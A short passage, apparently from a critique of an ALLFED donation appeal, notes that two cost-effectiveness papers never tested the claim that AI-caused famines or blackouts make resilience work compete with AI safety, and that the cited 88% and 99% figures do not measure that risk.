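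According to the appeal, resilience could compete with AI safety even if advanced AI arrived soon, because AI might cause the disasters that ALLFED prepares for. Neither cost-effectiveness paper tested that argument. A donor who finds it persuasive would still need to consider how likely AI is to cause a famine or a long blackout that people could survive, because the 88% and 99% figures don't measure that likelihood.
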